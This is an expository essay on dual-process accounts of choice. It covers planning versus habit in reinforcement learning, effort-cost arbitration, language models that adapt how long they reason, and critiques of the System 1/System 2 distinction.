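A shortage of resources doesn't show that people use them well. Neither does the original two-step task, because planning earns almost no extra reward in it. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, designed a version in which planning earns more. Each trial begins on one of two screens, each showing a different pair of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always goes to the first of two planets and the other to the second, and the rewards on the planets change slowly.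 After a good reward on a planet, a planner will try to return there from either screen. A model-free learner has learned only about the ship it took, so it must learn separately which ship to choose on the other screen. Among 184 people, those who planned more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.55). In the original task the correlation was only 0.10.

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) then varied the stakes in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*. Before each trial, people learned whether its reward would be five times the usual amount. In the new task, the median weight on planning was 0.65 at low stakes and 0.87 at high stakes, according to the paper's supplement. Another group did the original task, and their planning did not change reliably. They had noticed the stakes, because they more consistently chose the option they valued more highly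 when the stakes were high. So people planned more for a larger reward only when planning would help them win it.

This is the best evidence for the budget view. It counts against models in which certainty or reliability alone decides which controller acts, because multiplying a reward by five makes neither controller more accurate. The model by Keramati and colleagues could predict more planning at high stakes if the stored values grew with the stakes, but it would then predict the same increase in the original task, since it assumes that planning always finds the right answer.

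### Deciding how long to decide

An agent that calculates whether planning is worthwhile also spends effort on that calculation. It might then need to calculate whether the calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end. Keramati and colleagues reply that their formula is much quicker to compute than a plan. Kool and colleagues think it still requires too much computation. They suggest that the brain learns by trial and error how much reward each controller brings in a given task, subtracts a fixed penalty for planning, and uses the controller with the higher result.

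This stops the regress, but it makes the decision to plan depend on its own cached value, which can be out of date. Held and colleagues, for example, gave 140 students the spaceship task. For the first 125 trials, one group usually saw the same pair of ships as on the previous trial, so repeating a rewarded choice worked well. For the other group, the two pairs usually alternated, so planning worked better. Both groups then did 125 trials with an equal mix of repeats and changes. The students who had seen more changes in the first half planned more in the second, by 0.4 standard deviations.

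The result shows that people can learn how much to plan without being told. But both groups faced the same task in the second half, so unless planning took more effort for one group than the other, at least one group was planning too much or too little. An agent can make good use of its experience and still plan the wrong amount after conditions change.

The difficulty of choosing a controller may also explain why there are so few of them. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) ask why a mind should have two systems rather than one or many. More systems make an agent more flexible, but choosing between them takes more time and effort. They found that the best number depends on how variable the environment is and how hard it is to tell which system to use. Under a plausible range of conditions, the best design has two systems, a fast one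 that does not deliberate and a slower, more accurate one. Evolution may still have produced two controllers for other reasons.

### One objective that produces two policies

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, reach a similar design from a different starting point. A learner that fits every detail of its past will also fit details that arose by chance, and so do badly in new situations. The minimum-description-length principle favours the rule that gives the shortest account of the data, counting the length of both the rule and the corrections it needs.

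Their agent has two neural networks that receive the same input. The default policy gives each action a probability. The control policy revises these probabilities and always makes the final choice. Training maximises a single quantity:

reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + deviation of the control policy from the default)

The factor λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each bit of complexity and deviation. Suppose the default policy goes left with 90% probability and right with 10%. A control policy that always goes right deviates by log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits, while one that always goes left deviates by log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits. If λ is 0.1, the penalty for always going right is about 0.32 larger, so it is the better of the two policies only if it earns at least that much extra reward.

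In one simulation, a cue told the agent which of two places to go to, and one place came up more often in training. The complete agent could reach either place, but when the researchers removed the control network, it went to the more common one whatever the cue. The default network had learned to ignore the cue without being programmed to. In a simulated Stroop task, the default policy read the word, and the control policy overrode it when the agent had to name the ink colour. Given a choice, the agent also preferred blocks of trials with fewer conflicting words, much as people avoid mentally demanding tasks.

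The model also reproduces the effect of long practice. The longer an action had earned reward, the more slowly the agent gave it up once reward no longer depended on it, and removing the default policy weakened this effect. But in the two-step task, the control policy looked like a planner and the default policy like a model-free learner only with carefully chosen settings. One objective can therefore produce the two standard controllers, although most settings produced mixtures of the two.

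Moskovitz and colleagues also give a different reason for having habits. They think a simple default is useful because it captures what many tasks have in common, and their agent learned new tasks faster than one trained without the penalties. Their account does not assume that the brain is short of capacity, so if they are right, habits would be useful even if thinking took no effort.

### Language models that choose how long to reason

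Every token of a language model's reasoning takes time and computation, so the same trade-off applies. Often someone or something other than the model makes part of the decision about how much it reasons. *Exstill* (2026) lists effort settings that run from none to max for OpenAI's reasoning models and from low to max for Claude. GPT-5 instead sends each request to either a fast model or one that reasons more.

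De Sabbata and colleagues trained models to make the decision themselves, with this reward:

log(chance of the correct answer with reasoning) − log(chance without it) − cost per token × number of tokens

The reward is the amount by which reasoning raises the natural log of the correct answer's probability, compared with answering immediately, minus a penalty for each token. Suppose the penalty is 0.005 per token and the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning, for a total penalty of 0.5. On a hard question, reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain is 1.39, so the reward is 0.89. On an easy question, the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The gain is only 0.05, so the reward is −0.45. After training on their best-scoring chains of thought, two small Llama models used 23% and 32% fewer tokens than versions trained only for correct answers, and were slightly more accurate.

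More recent work trains the choice directly. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response with a token that selects no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. The model was more accurate in the two quicker modes than in the long one, which suggests that it kept long reasoning for harder problems. Its overall accuracy stayed close to that of the original model. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) trains only the token that starts the reasoning. However, models can lose accuracy on hard problems when they reason less, which *When2Think* (2026) calls an "efficiency tax".

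Without such training, many models are poor at matching how much they reason to how hard the problem is. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on hard problems and very easy questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. Reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on the hard problems from 18.9% to 55.5%. On the easy questions, it raised accuracy only from 96.9% to 98.3% and used an average of 1,632 tokens per question. The best model, o3, scored 71.1% on a measure that combines performance on both sets. Methods that reduced overthinking often made models reason too little on hard problems. *OckBench* (2025), which now covers some newer models, reports that Qwen3.5-9B used an average of 116,200 tokens and was right 21.5% of the time, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B used 26,200 and was right 67.5% of the time.

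Models tend to write more on problems that take people longer, so they do respond to difficulty. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) found this even for problems that involve inferring the best explanation. But *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found that people and models differ in when they stop. On the same visual puzzles, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while models wrote more when they failed. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the finding compares different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. The pattern was also less clear on a task about logical relations.

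People may give up when they see little prospect of progress, while models carry on. But a long attempt that fails may still have been worth making, because an agent has to decide whether to continue before it knows how the attempt will end. Wang proposes giving the same model random token limits on the same problem. If accuracy stopped rising while the reasoning kept growing, the extra reasoning would be wasted. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes a related test that stops a chain of thought at several points to find where accuracy peaks, then measures how much reasoning comes after that peak and how much accuracy is lost.

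### Errors that larger rewards do not remove

Saving effort explains why an agent doesn't plan, but it less easily explains why an agent finishes planning and then ignores the answer, since the agent has already made the effort to plan. Defenders of this view can reply that holding back a habitual or built-in response also takes effort. If so, people should hold back such responses more often when more is at stake.

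Algermissen and den Ouden tested this with 55 people in *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*. They used a go/no-go task like the one described earlier, in which people are too ready to press for a gain and too slow to press to avoid a loss. On half the trials, a red circle meant that gains and losses would be five times larger. If people weigh the benefits of self-control against the effort it takes, they should have made fewer of these errors when they saw the circle.

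People made just as many errors at high stakes as at low stakes, even though they responded more slowly, especially when the correct response went against the built-in one. Algermissen and den Ouden suggest that people may have tried harder without using the extra control effectively, or that the prospect of a large reward may itself have interfered with responding. The stakes may also have been too low to matter, although a fivefold increase was enough to change planning in the spaceship task.

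It is at least as hard to see how saving effort could explain why the pigeons kept pecking a key when pecking lost them food, or why a language model, in a few cases, reasoned at length and then moved towards a wall that it could correctly describe. On the other hand, people's tendency to plan less as value conflict grows may be more sensible than it seemed, because planning is unlikely to change the choice when cached values strongly favour one option.

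### Conflict within an optimal compromise

If an agent manages its budget perfectly, whether it still contains conflict depends on how it saves effort. If it skips planning because planning would take too much effort, it has only one ranking of the actions at that moment, the one from its cached values. Planning would have produced a different ranking, but the agent never planned. In such cases the budget view does explain the conflict away.

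If an agent makes a plan and also keeps a default that takes less effort, it has two rankings of its options, and these can disagree even when there is a good reason to keep both. In another of Moskovitz and colleagues' simulations, the agent chose between options with several features. When the researchers lowered the penalty for deviation, the control policy took more of the features into account, while the default policy still relied mainly on one. Both policies came from the same objective, which penalizes every disagreement between them.

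Conflict and waste can also occur separately. A language model that writes 1,600 tokens about a steel rod wastes effort without any conflict if its immediate answer is the same as the one it reaches by reasoning. The two policies in Moskovitz and colleagues' agent favour different actions, but the agent wastes nothing by the standard of its own objective. Training it without the default policy would end the disagreement but slow its learning of each new task.

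## Are there really two systems?

Disagreement between controllers would matter less if the controllers existed only in the way researchers divide up the mind. Psychologists often describe human thought as a contest between a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Many writers treat cached values and planning as a mathematical version of this contest, but critics reply that the mind does not divide into two systems.

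Critics are right that fast, automatic, unconscious and habitual processes do not form one system, and that neither model-free nor model-based learning is a single mechanism. But conflict requires only two rankings of the available actions, held at the same time, each with its own effect on what the agent does.

### How the two systems came together

From the 1970s onwards, psychologists in several fields, often unaware of each other's work, proposed that people think in two ways. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) describes how these proposals merged. In 1999, Stanovich put about a dozen of the theories into one table, with the contrasting traits they gave to the two kinds of thinking. He labelled the two kinds System 1 and System 2 so as not to favour any one theory. By 2004 his list had grown to 23 theories. Daniel Kahneman later popularised the labels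 in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (Sotala, *Dual Process Theory (System 1 & System 2)*). Güss and Powell (2026) still count the theory among the most influential in cognitive psychology.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow |
| Awareness | Unconscious | Conscious |
| Control | Automatic | Controlled |
| Method | Association | Rules |
| Capacity | High | Limited |
| Basis for decisions | Past experience | Expected consequences |
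| Typical answers | Biased | Correct |

People added habit and model-free learning to the list because of the row about decisions. A cached value sums up past experience, while a plan predicts consequences. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* points out that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* compares model-free and model-based learning to habitual and goal-directed behaviour. The equation for a cached value does not imply that the value is unconscious or hard to control, but once model-free learning matched System 1 in one row, it was easy to assume that it matched in the others.

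### Do the traits occur together?

Keren and Schul questioned in 2009 whether the traits attributed to each system go together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer later raised a similar doubt, arguing that six either-or traits allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only two would occur if the mind divided neatly into two systems. Evans and Stanovich reply that no theory in psychology could meet that standard, and that no particular theorist had proposed it.

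Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) restate a stronger objection in *The Insidious Number Two*. They argue that nobody has shown that the four traits used to divide processes into two types (conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable) correlate, and that there are good reasons to think they do not. They also find the traits themselves incoherent, and conclude that psychologists should abandon the division.

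One of their examples is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The price that tends to come to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes their argument that this first answer is uncontrollable but intentional. They call it uncontrollable because no experiment has made people think of another price first, and intentional because 10 cents comes to mind only because people are trying to solve the problem. In the usual picture, System 1 processes are both uncontrollable and unintentional.

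A single example shows only that two traits don't always occur together. Finding out how often they occur separately would require measuring many different processes. But the animal experiments give another reason to doubt that there are just two systems. Cached values, value-free habits and a pigeon's approach to a light would all count as System 1, although they are learned from different things and would need different remedies.

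### What Evans and Stanovich give up, and what they keep

Evans and Stanovich concede much of this. They agree that the many labels have caused confusion and that several of the traits are vague. They write that grouping the theories together "seemed a good idea at the time". They no longer use the terms System 1 and System 2, which wrongly suggest exactly two systems. They think the fast side includes emotional reactions, innate responses, conditioning and well-practised skills, which may have little in common in the brain. They also reject the idea that intuition is always wrong and deliberation always right.

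Some dual-process theorists distinguish between Type 1 and Type 2 processes. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes little demand on working memory, which holds a limited amount of information in mind for a short time. A Type 2 process needs working memory and allows people to reason about imagined situations without confusing them with real ones. The two types often also differ in speed and other traits, but these differences do not define them.

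Melnikoff and Bargh object that a defining feature unrelated to any other feature would make no predictions. They also quote several recent passages in which defenders of the theory still describe Type 1 processes as fast and effortless. The first objection would succeed against a definition with no further consequences, but if only one of two processes needs working memory, giving people something else to remember should disrupt only that one, and researchers can test this.

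The best-known test uses arguments whose conclusions may or may not be believable. For instance: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow. Evans, Barston and Pollard found in 1983 that people accepted the arguments as valid at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
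|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

On average, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability raised it by 47. In later experiments, time pressure or a memory task made people less logical but more swayed by belief. If hurrying people merely made them guess, the acceptance rates for all four combinations of validity and believability would move towards 50%, and both effects would shrink.

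Evans and Stanovich accept that the four figures alone show two influences on the answer, and that a single process could take both into account. They base their case for two processes on the effects of time pressure and memory load, on brain scans in which different areas were active for logical and belief-based answers, and on the finding that more intelligent people are better at resisting the influence of belief, at least when told to reason logically.

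### Conflict between two intuitions

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises the common assumption that only deliberation can produce the logical answer to a reasoning problem like the following. In one of his examples, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from either a small tray with 10 marbles, one of them red, or a large tray with 100 marbles, nine of them red. The small tray offers a 10% chance and the large one 9%, but people often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles.

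In two-response experiments, people first answer such problems as fast as they can, often while holding something else in memory, and then answer again with as much time as they want. Those who get the right answer the second time usually gave it the first time too. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, restricting people's ability to deliberate lowered their accuracy on a range of reasoning problems from 62% to 52%, so deliberation helped, but most correct answers did not seem to need it.

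The older theory also has trouble explaining what starts deliberation. If people deliberate when their intuition conflicts with the logical answer, and only deliberation can produce the logical answer, they would have to deliberate before they could discover a reason to. De Neys avoids this circle by supposing that both answers can arise as intuitions, because adults have practised principles such as fractions until they became automatic. The mind then calculates its uncertainty from the strengths of the two intuitions, each between 0 and 1:

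uncertainty = 1 − |strength of first intuition − strength of second intuition|

Deliberation starts when uncertainty rises above a threshold, say 0.7, and stops when uncertainty falls back below it. Someone whose intuition for the large tray has a strength of 0.9 and whose intuition for the small tray has a strength of 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.4, and picks the large tray without deliberating. Someone more used to fractions might have strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, which give an uncertainty of 0.9, so this person deliberates. If deliberation weakens the intuition for the large tray to 0.4, uncertainty drops to 0.6, and the person stops deliberating and picks the small tray.

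The formula may explain why people in the two-step task seemed to plan less when their cached values strongly favoured one option. If cached values act like intuitions, a large gap between the options' values means low uncertainty, and so little deliberation. It is less clear why people also tended to be more cautious in those cases.

De Neys concedes that deliberation sometimes corrects a wrong intuition. He admits that no experiment can rule out the older view completely, since people might deliberate a little even in the shortest time allowed. He takes no position on whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. But if he is right, a person can be in conflict before System 2 has done anything, because both competing answers come from System 1.

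### Model-free and model-based learning have parts in common

Reinforcement learning describes the two systems with equations instead of a loose list of traits. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) argues that this does not justify dividing learning into two systems, because model-free and model-based learning are each made up of smaller processes, some of which they share. Both need the brain to convert a reward, such as a slice of apple, into a number, such as 5. Both also need a rule for turning values into choices, including when to try something new, and a way to recognise which situation the animal is in.

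Recognition alone can produce behaviour that looks like very fast learning. Animals that stopped responding because the reward stopped can quickly start again when it returns. With a learning rate of 0.1, a cached value of 10 takes 22 unrewarded trials to fall below 1, and then 21 rewarded trials to climb back above 9. An animal that recovers much faster has probably recognised an earlier situation and reused the value stored for that situation.

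Collins and Cockburn also doubt that a single brain process produces all the behavior that fits a model-free equation. The same equation can describe programs that need millions of trials or people who learn within a few, depending on whether its learning rate is low or high. They think the brain's dopamine-based learning is fairly slow, and that much of the fast learning is really working memory. Experiments have separated working memory from the slower learning by varying how much people had to remember. Some of what looks like a cached value in a person may therefore be a memory of the last few trials.

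Habits also match model-free learning less closely than goal-directed behaviour matches planning. People who are more goal-directed on one kind of test tend to show more model-based control on another, but researchers have had trouble finding a similar link between habits and model-free control.

Collins and Cockburn think the brain has many ways of choosing, and they credit the division into model-free and model-based learning with real progress. Two controllers that share parts can still conflict if they estimate value differently. But shared parts make experiments harder to interpret. If a drug makes people plan less, it may have affected their memory, their map of the task or their ability to keep a goal in mind.

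### Two systems by design

These doubts mostly concern what researchers can infer about a brain. In an actor-critic program, the division between actor and critic is written in the code, and an engineer can list every part they share. But the traits in the table don't distinguish the actor from the critic. Both may be equally fast and automatic, and neither needs anything like working memory. They can still rank actions differently, so two components can conflict without resembling System 1 and System 2.

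Ashton and Franklin compare a trained model-free agent to System 1 because it responds to a situation by looking up an action. They draw on Herbert Simon's view of intuition as recognition, in which a familiar situation reminds a person of what worked before. But they warn that the two systems are controversial in psychology, and that giving a program two systems does not make its design scientifically supported, so the design should be judged only by how much it improves the program's performance.

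Their comparison describes how the agent chooses more than how it learned. They note that planning can also produce a policy that the agent then looks up, as in AlphaGo Zero. They also observe that a typical reinforcement-learning agent has only one process for choosing actions. Such an agent can therefore resemble System 1 without being in conflict, because it has no second process to favour a different action.

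Some engineers build in the second process on purpose. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* describes GEMS, a simulated person who lives in a three-dimensional home. Its habits come from a list of 571 everyday habitual behaviours that the researchers collected from earlier studies. A language model picks some to suit the character and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. When something in the surroundings resembles the cue for a habit, the habitual controller proposes that action. The goal-directed controller proposes other actions, uses a language model to imagine where all of them would lead, and rates how well each outcome would serve the current goal. An arbiter then scores every action:

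score = w × planned value + (1 − w) × habit strength

The weight w is how strongly the character usually favors goal-directed control, and it shrinks when the character is stressed, exhausted or mentally busy. Suppose the character wants to finish a letter, but seeing a phone triggers a habit of picking it up.

| Action | Planned value | Habit strength | Score when relaxed (w = 0.7) | Score under stress (w = 0.35) |
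|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the letter | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Pick up the phone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

The relaxed character writes and the stressed one picks up the phone, although neither controller's ranking has changed. In studies with 94 participants, GEMS produced more believable behaviour than earlier agents. This is evidence that habits make a simulated person more lifelike, but not that human brains contain the same two controllers.

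GEMS has two rankings at once, and either can determine the action. But its habits did not come from reward, and its designers chose not to model how habits form, so the agent cannot unlearn a habit that keeps interfering. GEMS therefore clearly shows conflict between controllers, but not that a single reward can produce it. The navigation agent that combines model-free values, model-based values and a Pavlovian bias comes closer to showing this, because the first two are estimates of reward. Three things influence its choices, and conflict can involve more than two controllers.

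### Quick answers from one network

In a language model, the same weights produce both quick and reasoned answers, so the two-system label is an analogy. It fits fairly well in one respect, since a model's written reasoning holds intermediate results for later use, much as working memory does, while its immediate answer uses no such text. The title *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* suggests a similar view of people. However, Evans and Stanovich hold that a true difference of type implies distinct underlying systems, which a single network need not contain.

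The analogy would be stronger if models' quick answers were wrong in the same ways as people's. A human-like intuitive error is a specific, tempting answer that further thought can correct, such as 10 cents for the ball in the bat-and-ball problem. DeepSeek-R1's early preference for the Python 2 answer was close to this. Smaller models' preference for familiar actions in the button game also resembles human behaviour.

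Other errors fit a two-system account poorly. gpt-oss-20b leaned towards "right", which was hardly a tempting solution. With some nested sentences, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet less accurate about implausible events, whereas people judging arguments are more influenced by plausibility when they are hurried.

Researchers could make the experiment with believable conclusions a closer test by interrupting a model's reasoning at different points and checking whether its early errors favour believable conclusions, favour "yes" whatever the argument, or are close to random. Even if the model's errors matched people's perfectly, that would not show that it has two systems, because a network trained to predict human writing may have learned to reproduce human mistakes.

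### Conflict or mere fluctuation?

If conflict requires only two evaluations that can disagree and affect action, we risk finding it everywhere. Suppose the driver still takes the usual turn on 30% of the days when the radio announces a closure. Perhaps planning always favours the longer road, the cached value always favours the turn, and the cached value controls the choice on 30% of these days. Or perhaps the driver has a single estimate for each road, and small daily variations in these estimates put the usual turn ahead 30% of the time.

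The driver's choices would look the same in both cases, but the second driver never has two rankings at once. This driver's preferences fluctuate, and if that counted as a conflict, every slightly random agent would be in conflict with itself.

Now suppose a phone call distracts the driver, who would otherwise reject the usual turn most of the time. If the distraction only adds random variation to a single estimate, it can make the driver take that turn more often, but no more than half the time. If it instead shifts control to the cached value, the driver might take the turn nine times in ten. Evans and Stanovich apply the same reasoning to belief and logic.

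However, a single system could pass this test if its preference shifted predictably from the familiar road to the longer one as the driver thought about the news. An interrupted driver would then usually take the familiar road without ever holding two rankings at once. The forced answers of language models may be like this. To show conflict, researchers need evidence that the losing ranking is still present when the agent acts.

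De Neys cites evidence that people tend to be slower and less confident when they give a tempting wrong answer to a reasoning problem than when the tempting answer is right, even under conditions meant to prevent deliberation. The correct answer seems to have affected them even though they rejected it. But a single system comparing two nearly equal options would hesitate too. Removing one controller, as in the rats with brain damage, is more informative because damage to a single fluctuating system should make choices more erratic rather than more sensible.

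Nobody would say that a shopper who weighs price against quality contains two controllers, even though the two considerations may favour different products and both affect the choice. The shopper's final judgement already includes the price, which has no further influence once that judgement is made. The driver's plan likewise includes everything the driver knows about the two roads, but the cached value still biases the driver towards the closed one. Similarly, the light still attracts the pigeon even though the pigeon has learned what it loses by pecking.

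So each evaluation must also affect action without going through the other. AlphaGo Zero meets this condition less clearly than the driver does. During search, the network's first choice affects the move only by guiding the search, so it is more like one of the shopper's considerations than a competing controller.
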